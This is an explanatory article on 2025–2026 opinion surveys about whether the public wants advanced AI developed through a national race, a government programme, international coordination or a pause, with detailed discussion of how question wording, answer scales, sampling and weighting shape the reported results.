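# Race, government programme or coordination: what surveys show about how the public wants advanced AI developed

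## The options and how surveys ask about them

Governments, AI companies and campaigners disagree about how the world should build its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Pollsters have asked the public about this, mostly in the United States and mostly in 2025 and 2026. The dispute centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, or superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all of it. Some people want their own country to build these systems first, some want a government to take charge, some want rivals to agree on rules, and some want the work to stop.

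It is hard to say how many people hold each view, because the share that appears to favour a race depends heavily on which other answers pollsters offer and whether the question mentions a race's possible downsides.

### The courses people choose between

In a race, companies or states develop AI as fast as they can to be ahead of their rivals. The US government is the clearest advocate of this approach. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and proposes to win with lighter regulation, more data centres and electricity, and exports of American systems to allies.

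In regulated private development, companies build advanced AI under government rules. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) defends a version in which anyone in the world can buy shares in the companies. This would include rival governments, giving them a stake in the first AGI and perhaps less reason to race for their own. Bostrom thinks the present arrangement is roughly like this.

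In a single-state programme, one government is in charge of funding and direction. Much of the debate about this option began with the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which lists such a programme first among its key recommendations. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Companies would do much of the work under multiyear government contracts, and a "DX rating" from the Pentagon would give their orders national priority. The commission also described the programme as dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, so a survey that makes people choose between "a race" and "a government programme" separates two things the commission wanted together.

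In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer to model a national AI programme on the Apollo moon programme rather than the Manhattan Project, because Apollo was civilian and public. They expect a secret military project to concentrate power and increase suspicion of AI. They estimate that each historical programme cost about 0.4 per cent of US output a year, equivalent to about $100 billion a year in today's economy.

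A multinational project would have several governments build AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental satellite organisation, with nine founding countries, 52 per cent of the votes for the United States, and a ban on training frontier models (the most capable of their day) outside the project. The proposal is tentative, and "international" in it means a US-led group of democracies that China could join later. Survey respondents who hear "an international project" might easily picture the United Nations instead.

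With shared standards, rivals keep competing but all accept the same safety rules and tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls for such standards among AI companies in democratic countries, along with limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-wide body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

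A pause stops some or all development for a time, and a ban stops it indefinitely. The best-known call for a pause is a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about their dangers, and he insists that the "pacing" he wants now does not mean halting.

People answered the 2026 polls while this argument was going on. American policy still aimed at dominance. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei's essay. Later that month the US and Chinese presidents agreed on a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*,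 2026), though experts expected it to provide notices of incidents, not comprehensive governance (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged safety coordination (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). According to the US Treasury secretary, the two still agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

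### Four ways to ask the same thing

The table gives an invented example of each common type of question a pollster might use to find out whether people want their country to hurry towards AGI. The last column shows how one imaginary man would answer each question, though his opinion never changes. He wants his country to be first, but he would not skip safety tests to achieve that, and he would be happiest if rival countries had to pass the same tests.

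| Type of question | Invented wording | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How important is it that our country develops AGI before any other country does? | Very important |
| Two-way choice | Which is closer to your view: develop AGI as fast as possible, even with less safety testing, or test thoroughly, even if another country gets there first? | Test thoroughly |
| Single-choice menu | Which one do you prefer: develop AGI as fast as possible; put a government programme in charge; agree on safety rules with rivals and go on competing; stop for now? | Agree on rules and go on competing |
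| One-at-a-time support | Do you support or oppose each of these: public money to reach AGI first; compulsory safety tests; an agreement with rival countries; a pause until the tests are ready? | Support all four |

This respondent counts as wanting to win on the rating question, but as preferring to lose rather than cut corners on the two-way choice. He chooses coordination from the menu, and on the last question he supports both a race and a pause. His answers are consistent with one another, but campaigners for almost any position could cite one of them as support.

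A rating shows how much people like a goal when they don't have to give anything up for it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), respondents rated how important US leadership in developing "AI" was to them. Where the scale runs from 0 to 10, as one does in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, someone also has to decide whether a 6 counts as a yes. Some ratings measure only perceptions, not preferences. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), random groups rated either the US or China in AI research and development, compared with other industrialised countries. A respondent could think that China does excellent research without wanting anyone to race it.

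Questions with two options present a trade-off, but the pollster chooses what it is. For example, a respondent who believes that careful testing would help his country win can't say so if the question makes him choose between testing and winning.

Menus have a different weakness: they split support between similar options. If 31 per cent of people choose speed, 25 per cent a government programme, 24 per cent shared rules and 20 per cent a pause, speed is the most popular answer even though 69 per cent chose something else. Merging two of the other options would move speed to second place without anyone changing their mind.

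Asking for a yes or no on each policy separately avoids that problem but does not show how people rank the policies. If 70 per cent support a national effort to be first and 70 per cent support a treaty, then at least 40 per cent support both, and a government cannot tell from those figures which of the two those people would give up.

Policy people call our imaginary man's real position "bounded competition", meaning that rivals keep competing within limits that bind all of them. Because the term is jargon, a pollster would do better to describe the position than to name it. The closest questions are menus with an option like the third one in the table, and questions about support for common safety rules for all companies or all countries. A support question covers only part of the position, because people who want to end the competition and people who want to win it fairly can both say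 yes to common rules. A two-way choice between racing and cooperating does worse, since it presents the two as opposites.

### "AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" are different questions

Many polls ask about "AI" without defining it, so respondents may think of a chatbot, a factory robot or a hostile machine from a film. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports an experiment on whether the choice of term affects which applications people have in mind. Each respondent saw one of four terms at random (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and picked the applications that they thought used it. The researchers could then compare responses to the four terms for each of ten applications.

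"The most advanced AI" is narrower, but it means whatever is most advanced on the day of the interview, which changes within months. "AGI" is a technical term without a settled definition. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defined it as at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, then added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Forethought has in mind systems that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the people who do them now. People may think of a super-genius if they hear the commission's definition and of their jobs if they hear Forethought's.

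Superintelligence is a separate subject from AI in general. In a survey that the polling firm Public First repeats from year to year, only 23 per cent of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. That figure does not measure support for "AI", and a large majority for American leadership in "AI" does not show that people want superintelligence soon. The distinction between the terms is also becoming less clear. After the September 2026 summit, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" where others say "artificial intelligence", and VOA now tells its readers that super intelligence is what people commonly call AI. If that usage spreads, polls about "superintelligence" from 2025 and 2027 may not be about the same thing.

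### Who answers, and how precise the numbers are

Pollsters find respondents for online surveys in two main ways. They build probability panels by inviting people chosen at random, usually from a list of home addresses, and nobody can volunteer. Opt-in panels are much cheaper and consist of people who signed up themselves, often for small rewards.

Opt-in samples are also less accurate than probability-based panels, at least on questions whose answers can be checked. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compared three of each, which gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults in the summer of 2021. Measured against 28 benchmarks, such as government statistics, the probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. No such benchmark exists for how many people want a race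 to AGI, so surveys of those opinions can't be checked this way.

Enns and Marshall (2026) disagree in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, arguing that a random sample is no longer a useful sign of quality. They work for a survey firm that sells both random and non-random samples, but they have a point, because inviting people at random doesn't ensure that they answer.

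Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. If women are 60 per cent of the respondents and 51 per cent of the population, each woman's answer counts as 0.85 of a person (51/60) and each man's as about 1.23 (49/40). Pew Research Center weighted every sample in its comparison on twelve variables, including age, education, religion and how often people use the internet, and the opt-in samples still had the larger errors. Weights correct only for traits that the pollster has measured. If people who join survey panels are unusually keen on new technology, and no question measures that, weighting won't remove the resulting bias.

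The margin of error covers only the chance variation in who is sampled. For a share p among n people drawn at random, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It is largest when p is one half, so pollsters quote it for that case. With 2,000 respondents it is 1.96 × √(0.25/2000), or about 2.2 percentage points, and with 1,040 it is about 3.0.

Weighting widens the true margin of error because some answers count for more than others, so the sample behaves like a smaller one. The design effect measures this loss of precision. If a poll of 1,040 people reports a margin of 3.4 points where the simple formula gives 3.04, the implied design effect is (3.4/3.04)², or about 1.25, and the 1,040 interviews carry as much information as roughly 830 unweighted ones. Not every pollster makes this correction. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey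 of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, gives the uncorrected margin of 2.2 points, although the firm weighted its sample. With a design effect of 1.25, the margin would be about 2.4. How the respondents were recruited matters more. The firm describes them as randomly selected and reached them by text message and through a panel. If the panel was opt-in, the formula has no firm basis for that part of the sample. Researchscape, another pollster, tells its clients that a theoretical margin of error does not apply to its own non-probability samples.

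The quoted margin is also too small for most of the comparisons people make with it. In a poll of 2,000 where 45 per cent choose one answer and 40 per cent another, the margin on the five-point lead is about 4.0 points. For a subgroup of 500, such as the under-30s, the margin on a single answer's share is 4.4 points.

Results also depend on how a survey treats people who have no answer. If 40 per cent support a policy, 30 per cent oppose it and 30 per cent say "don't know", a pollster who drops the last group can report 57 per cent support. If the survey doesn't offer "don't know", most of that group will choose an answer anyway, and some of those answers will be non-attitudes, made up on the spot by people who had no view. Pew Research Center's 2026 survey found that three times as many Americans said China was ahead in AI as said the United States was, and many were not sure. The problem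 is probably worse for questions about superintelligence, because 44 per cent of the Americans in the Public First survey said they had not known that leading AI labs were trying to build it.

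## How much people want their country to lead

Three large American surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked how important it is for the United States to lead in AI. The headline shares who thought it important were 72, 79 and 43 per cent. Most of the difference probably comes from which answers the pollsters counted as "important". All three surveys asked about "AI" in general, not about AGI or superintelligence.

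### Where "important" begins

In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 members of its American Life Panel how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"), and RAND weighted the answers to match the US population. By far the most common answer was 10, chosen by 37 per cent, while 6 per cent chose 0. The average was about 7.3. The headline figure of 72 per cent is the share who chose 6 or more.

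RAND called this result "a resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans see AI as a contest their country must win. That is fair for the 37 per cent who chose "critical", but it overstates the view of the whole 72 per cent, which includes people who picked 6, only one step above the middle of the scale.

The answers about China looked almost the same. When RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, 38 per cent chose 10 and 72 per cent chose 6 or more. People who said they were more familiar with applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they were hardly more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that many people want American leadership because of the technology's benefits, and that worry about China comes from a broader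 sense of rivalry. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation with self-reported familiarity with AI, and people who like AI may well both use it more and want their country to be good at it.

Gallup ran its survey, also in 2025, with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that promotes American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 79 per cent of a nationally representative sample thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI technology than other countries. They don't separate those who felt strongly from those who mildly agreed. In the same survey, 85 per cent agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, so most of those who thought a US lead was important also believed the competition had begun.

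Between 22 and 28 June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults from its American Trends Panel how important, if at all, it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) reports that 22 per cent said extremely important, 21 per cent very, 34 per cent somewhat, 13 per cent not too and 9 per cent not at all. The 43 per cent in the headline is the sum of the first two.

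Pew's figure is 77 per cent, close to Gallup's 79, if it includes the 34 per cent who said "somewhat important". The headlines leave that group out, which makes it look as if support for American leadership nearly halved in a year. Whether 77 and 79 are the right figures to compare depends on how many of Gallup's 79 per cent gave a mild answer.

The same thing happens within a single survey. The table shows what share of people would count as finding leadership important if the pollster had chosen a different cutoff.

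| Lowest answer that counts as "important" | Share at or above it |
|---|---|
| RAND, 5 out of 10 | 85% |
| RAND, 6 out of 10 | 72% |
| RAND, 7 out of 10 | 65% |
| RAND, 8 out of 10 | 56% |
| RAND, 9 out of 10 | 44% |
| RAND, 10 out of 10 | 37% |
| Pew, "somewhat important" | 77% |
| Pew, "very important" | 43% |
| Pew, "extremely important" | 22% |

In RAND's survey, 44 per cent of Americans gave a 9 or higher, and in Pew's, 43 per cent said "very important". If Americans felt the same way in both years, "very important" would correspond to about 9 or higher on RAND's scale, and "somewhat important" would begin between 5 and 6. RAND's headline figure would therefore include most of the people whom Pew's leaves out.

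Labels also affect how people answer. On a scale from 0 to 10 with words only at the ends, respondents decide what a 7 means, and someone without strong feelings can choose 5. Pew's scale has no neutral answer. Its middle option is "somewhat important", so someone who doesn't care much is likely to choose that and appear mildly supportive. The words "if at all" push answers slightly the other way by implying that it's acceptable to think leadership unimportant.

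Pew also did not offer "not sure" as an answer to its question about leadership, and almost nobody skipped the question. When Pew asked in the same survey which country was more advanced, "not sure" was an option, and a third of people chose it. Some of the 34 per cent who answered "somewhat important" to the leadership question may therefore have had no view before Pew asked.

Opinion could also have changed. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that in 2025, 40 per cent of Americans told Public First that AI would make society better and 36 per cent that it would make society worse. A year later the shares were 31 and 40 per cent. People who have become more negative about a technology may also care less about leading in it, which would help to explain why 37 per cent gave RAND the highest possible answer in 2025 and only 22 per cent gave it to Pew in 2026.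 A pollster would have to ask the public the same question twice to separate a real decline from the effect of the scale.

### Leadership beside other goals

A rating is more informative when the same people rate several goals on the same scale. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults how important various aims should be in the US government's approach to AI. It surveyed them online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September 2026, using NORC's probability-based panel. The margin of error of 2.9 points implies a design effect of about 1.9, so the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people.

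About eight in ten people said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Majorities also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm highly. About half did so for technological innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

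That puts competition at a little under half, close to the 43 per cent Pew had found three months earlier with the same two answers, "extremely" and "very" important. The agreement is reassuring because Pew asked about being the world's leader and AP-NORC asked about competing, which a country can do without leading. AP-NORC also asked about other aims, and competition ranked near the bottom of its list. RAND had concluded from its own survey that Americans think winning the race "should be a top national priority", but it could not show that because it asked people to rate leadership with no other aims for comparison.

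The order of the ratings doesn't show which aim people would give up for another. Some may see competing with China as the way for the United States to keep AI under human control, or at least under the control of people they prefer.

In the same poll, 64 per cent of respondents thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The interviews took place while leaders of AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown, which may have raised the share who said too quickly.

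Many of the people who think AI is developing too fast must also want their country to lead. If 64 per cent think the pace is too high and 77 per cent think American leadership is at least somewhat important, then at least 41 per cent think both. This estimate is rough because Labow's figure and Pew's come from different samples, taken three months apart. These people may want every country to slow down and still want their own to be ahead.

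A poll from earlier in the year also ranked leadership below safety, but its sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, gains if politicians believe that copyright is popular and that beating China is not. The poll found more support for AI guardrails and for protecting copyright than for the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The campaign is a coalition of creative organisations, and generative AI threatens the work of many of the people in it. According to *Copyright and AI policy needs precision not panic*, a hostile account from the Foundation for American Innovation, the campaign's members include the Recording Industry Association of America and the Authors Guild, and it urges AI companies to negotiate licences with rightsholders.

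AP-NORC had no such stake and found a similar ranking, so the guardrails result is believable. The copyright result still needs support from a pollster with nothing to gain. The last item was also about "technology", which covers far more than AI. Respondents could also take "guardrails" to mean almost anything.

### Who people think is ahead

People might understand "leading" as catching up if they believe China has already overtaken the United States, or as keeping a lead if they believe the United States is still ahead. Survey estimates of how many Americans hold each belief vary widely.

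In 2026, Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, and 12 per cent said the United States while 36 per cent said China. But in a Public First poll from the same year, 51 per cent of Americans said their own country was leading and 24 per cent said China, according to Wilkins in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*. In 2025, Gallup had instead asked whether the United States was moving ahead of other countries, keeping pace or falling behind.

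| Survey | What respondents judged | US ahead | Level | US behind | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | US progress compared with other countries | 12% | 34% | 22% | 32% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Whether the US or China is more advanced in developing AI | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| Wilkins (Public First), 2026 | Whether the US or China is leading in AI | 51% | No share reported | 24% | 25% |

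Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. It has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs (GZERO Media, 2026). Politico published the results on 15 June, a week before Pew began its interviews, so a sudden change of opinion probably doesn't explain the difference.

The answer options account for some of the gap. Pew let people say that the two countries were about equally advanced. Public First's three reported shares add up to 100 per cent without that answer, so people who thought the countries were level would have had to pick one or say they didn't know. If all 18 per cent who told Pew "about equally advanced" had picked the United States instead, its share would have risen to 30 per cent. Pew also had 8 points more unsure respondents than Public First, and moving those to the United States as well would bring it to 38 per cent,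 still 13 points short of Public First's 51. The missing option also doesn't explain why a much smaller share chose China in Public First's poll, because removing one answer gives people no reason to abandon another.

Differences between the samples don't seem large enough to explain the gap either. *New Polling for Google UK* (Walkden, 2026) describes another 2026 Public First poll, of adults in the United Kingdom, which used an anonymous online survey weighted by age, gender, region and social grade. If the firm recruited its American respondents in a similar way, they probably included too many people who are comfortable with technology. Such people do think somewhat better of American AI. In Pew's survey, 16 per cent of chatbot users put the United States ahead, compared with 9 per cent of everyone else. But 36 per cent of chatbot users chose China, so even a sample made up entirely of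 them would have given a result far from Public First's. The highest share for the United States in any group Pew compared was 18 per cent, among men.

That leaves the wording as the most likely cause. Pew asked who was "more advanced". Press accounts of Public First's question differ. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* says it was about "AI capability and innovation", while Dahlkamp writes of the "dominant AI superpower". A question about dominance could easily make people think of the companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini and the money they spend, while one about who is more advanced could make them think of Chinese robots and factories. This is a guess. Pollsters could test it by giving each wording to a random half of the same sample.

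For now, the safer conclusion is that few Americans are confident that their country is ahead. Pew and Gallup both put that group at 12 per cent, although Gallup asked whether the country was gaining or losing ground, and a country can lose ground while still ahead. This lack of confidence may have little to do with AI in particular. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of Americans think China has already surpassed the United States in overall power and influence, or will do so within five years.

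Public First found that people in 11 of the 15 countries tended to put China first. Wilkins reports that China was the most common answer in Canada and France, with 40 per cent each, in Britain, with 44 per cent, and in Mexico, with 49 per cent. Many people in these countries gave no answer. These shares are lower than the clear majority that The Next Web describes in each of the 11 countries. Respondents favoured the Americans only in Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States itself.

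Pew found that men and Republicans were more likely than women and Democrats both to call leadership important and to think the United States already had it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people want to lead because they fear they are behind. People can also admire a country's technology without welcoming its leadership. The Next Web reports that when Public First asked whose AI models people trusted, China did not come first, and respondents generally preferred models from their own country.

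### The price of leading

Most people who want their country to lead in AI would accept slower development for the sake of safety. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent wanted their country to have the most advanced AI, and 80 per cent wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if that slowed development, so at least 59 per cent of the sample wanted both.

A rating also doesn't show how people want their country to lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of 2,299 registered voters surveyed in March 2025 supported maintaining America's lead in AI and slowing China's development of it. A country that slows its rival can stay ahead without speeding up. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive globally.

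People may want their country to lead without expecting to benefit much themselves. A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace poll found that very few Americans considered their country's global power unimportant, and that Americans would dislike seeing China overtake the United States. Yet 62 per cent said that their own lives would not get worse if China became more powerful. The poll's designers therefore doubt that the public would make significant sacrifices to stay ahead. Their questions covered national power as a whole, and a respondent who fears Chinese AI in particular might sacrifice more to prevent it.

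AI may also be different because racing to develop it carries its own dangers. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Many also wanted the United States to keep its lead, and respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk.

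## Choosing between speed and safety

When pollsters make Americans choose between developing AI fast and developing it carefully, the careful option almost always wins. Its share ranges from about half to four-fifths, while the share for speed ranges from 8 to 31 per cent. Some questions mention no drawback to being careful, some mention slower development, and a few mention that another country could take the lead. The careful option also varies, from keeping existing rules to stopping work on more powerful systems, and this variation seems to affect the answers at least as much as the drawback mentioned. Most of the questions are about "AI" in general, and the closest any comes to AGI is "extremely powerful AI".

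### When care costs nothing

In the simplest questions, respondents say which of two good things matters more. On 15 and 16 September 2026, a pollster asked 1,007 likely voters "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" According to *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary of the results, 76 per cent chose safety, 12 per cent innovation and 11 per cent "not sure", the three answers offered.

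The summary doesn't name a sponsor, and its format doesn't identify one. Its layout and sample description resemble those in *Generic Toplines* (2026), a January poll by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for caution. But *AI Principles* (2026), published on a different organisation's website, has the same layout and almost the same description, so several clients may just use the same polling service. The sponsor matters because a campaign group can choose when to run a poll and which results to publish, and this poll took place days after Amodei had called for slower progress.

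The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. Respondents first said whether they approved of Donald Trump and of his AI policy. Because 55 per cent thought he put innovation first, some of his critics may have chosen safety to show disapproval. That can't explain much of the result, since 73 per cent of Republicans also chose safety.

A poll with a known sponsor and a better sample found a similar result. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of registered voters wanted AI regulation to prioritise protecting the public, while 19 per cent wanted it to prioritise promoting innovation. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together in May 2026 and drew the 1,002 respondents at random from a national voter file.

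This preference dates back to at least July 2023, when YouGov asked 1,001 voters on behalf of the AI Policy Institute whether they would rather slow down or speed up AI development. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72 per cent preferred to slow down and 8 per cent to speed up. The institute was just as committed to caution then, but the result at least shows that the majority doesn't depend on arguments made in 2026.

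None of these questions shows how much innovation people would give up for the sake of safety.

### When care slows things down

Gallup's 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project asked people to choose between safety rules and speed, and stated the drawback of each. Vigers and Lall report that 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant "developing AI capabilities more slowly". Another 9 per cent wanted it to develop AI "as quickly as possible", even if that meant "reducing rules for AI safety and data security", and 11 per cent were unsure. The sponsor wants the United States to compete harder in technology, so it had no obvious reason to make speed look unpopular.

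The word "maintain" makes the result harder to interpret. It implies that rules already exist, although the country had no comprehensive AI law. People who wanted much stricter rules would have chosen the first statement, as would people who saw no reason to scrap the current ones. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. The statement also combines AI safety with data security, so people who care only about their personal data count as choosing safety over speed.

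The choice may also reflect how dangerous people think AI is. Among those who chose the rules, 30 per cent trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56 per cent of those who chose speed. Some of the 9 per cent who chose speed may value safety as much as everyone else does but expect fewer accidents if the rules are relaxed.

A Public First poll for Politico, which surveyed 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September 2026, had a much closer result. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31 per cent wanted it to continue, and 22 per cent didn't know.

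These shares probably come from a question about whether to pause AI development, rather than the poll's separate question about whether to risk falling behind other countries. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, the first question's two statements were that AI is already advanced enough and further improvement should be paused, and that work on more powerful systems should continue because humanity stands to benefit greatly.

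If that account is right, respondents who chose care in this poll had to agree to much more than those in Gallup's. They had to accept that AI is already good enough and that work on better systems should stop for a time. The alternative was also more attractive, because it offered benefits for humanity, while Gallup's came with weaker data security. It isn't surprising, then, that 48 per cent chose care, compared with 80 per cent in Gallup's poll.

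Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In each of these countries and the United States, more respondents favoured a pause (45 to 51 per cent) than favoured continuing (31 to 40 per cent). The American share for continuing was at or near the bottom of that range. When the question did not mention foreign competition, Americans were no keener than Canadians or Europeans to continue.

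### When another country might get there first

In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans about the AI race with other countries. TIME reports that 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" in order to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States.

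In this question, choosing the careful approach meant giving up a better chance of being first in exchange for protection from the country's enemies. Both answers therefore appealed to national security, and people whose main worry was China could reasonably have chosen either. The careful approach received 75 per cent, which is probably more than it would have received if the question had not mentioned terrorists.

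The institute's second question was about how to use the American lead. Half of respondents wanted the United States to use it to prevent any country from building powerful AI, through safety limits and "aggressive testing requirements". Another 23 per cent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible, to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The remaining 27 per cent chose neither.

Support for the careful answer was 25 points lower on this question than on the first, in the same sample. The mention of China may have contributed, but the careful answer was also far more ambitious. In the first question it meant withholding dangerous tools, while here it meant policing the rest of the world. People who doubted that the United States could or should do that had good reason to choose neither answer, even if they disliked the idea of a race.

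Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters in December what the top priority should be for US policy on AI development. Eighty per cent chose "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19 per cent chose "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". The pollsters drew the sample at random from a voter file and varied the order of the two answers.

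Fox's question gives China as a reason to hurry but doesn't mention that being careful could mean losing. It doesn't mention slowing down either, yet Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes the result as if "careful" meant "slow".

Another Fox poll suggests that many voters would not agree. According to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), about 60 per cent of 1,005 registered voters said in January that the use of AI was moving too quickly, about 30 per cent said the pace was right, and 6 per cent said it was too slow. If opinion hardly changed after December, when 80 per cent wanted careful development, at least 20 per cent of voters wanted careful development without thinking that things were moving too fast. This is only a rough estimate, because the January question was about the use of AI, not its development.

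The polling firm Change Research asked more directly about losing the lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports on the firm's survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted between 3 and 7 April 2026. When made to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI, even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. Swartz, the firm's head of product, does not give the exact wording or the percentages, so the majority could be anything above 50 per cent.

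Republican support for regulation was probably lower in the survey Swartz describes than in Gallup's or Fox's. Swartz says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, which would be an odd description of a result like Gallup's, where 79 per cent of Republicans chose rules. In March 2025, Change Research had found a majority for stricter rules in every party when the possible drawback was that American companies would become less competitive globally. Naming China may have reduced Republican support for regulation, or Republicans may have changed their minds over the year.

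Support for speed was highest in a separate question about falling behind, which Public First asked for Politico. Politico, as quoted by Goddard, described respondents as "split" on this question. According to Irtafax, almost half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

### Does naming China narrow the majority?

The table arranges the results by the alternative to care in each question. It omits choices for which the share of respondents favouring speed is not available.

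| Poll | What the question sets against care | Care | Speed | Unsure or neither | Lead of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Innovation, no cost named | 76% | 12% | 11% | 64 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Innovation, no cost named | 80% | 19% | about 1% | 61 |
| Axios (AI Policy Institute), July 2023 | Faster development, no cost named | 72% | 8% | about 20% | 64 |
| The Blaze (Politico), September 2026 | Benefits of more powerful AI | 48% | 31% | 22% | 17 |
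| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% | 11% | 71 |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A lead over China and other nations | 80% | 19% | 1% | 61 |
| TIME (AI Policy Institute), June 2024 | A decisive advantage over China | 50% | 23% | 27% | 27 |

The drawback named in a question does not fully explain the answers. If it did, the lead for care over speed would be largest where the question named no drawback and smallest where it named China. Instead, the lead is largest in Gallup's survey, where the question included a warning about slower development, and smallest in a question that apparently did not mention any rival country.

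Care led speed by 71 points in Gallup's survey, which did not mention China, and by 61 in Fox's December survey, which did. Mentioning China may have contributed to the difference, but the way the surveys treated undecided people could account for most of it. In both surveys 80 per cent chose care, while 9 per cent chose speed in Gallup's and 19 per cent in Fox's. Gallup's respondents could say they were unsure, and 11 per cent did. Fox apparently accepted "don't know" only from people who volunteered it, and 1 per cent did. If all of Gallup's unsure respondents had chosen speed when pressed, its share would have been 20 per cent, though they probably wouldn't all have done so.

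The two Fox polls make a better comparison, because the same firms surveyed the same kind of voters in the same way five months apart. Voters chose care by 80 to 19 whether the alternative was a lead over China or innovation. This is some evidence against the idea that mentioning China persuades many people to choose speed, but chance could hide a difference of three or four points. The May question was also about regulation instead of development, and "promoting innovation" may be about as attractive as beating China.

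Some polls also cover all adults and others only voters, but this doesn't explain why Politico's result was so much closer than the rest. In The Blaze's figures, Trump's voters favoured a pause over continuing by 44 per cent to 40, and his opponent's voters did so by 58 to 28. If the two groups were equally large, voters as a whole would have favoured a pause by 51 to 34. The lead would still be 17 points, with fewer people unsure.

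Timing doesn't explain the difference either. The Politico interviews took place while heads of AI companies were calling for slower development, which should have helped the careful side. *Trump and AI* found a 64-point lead in the same week.

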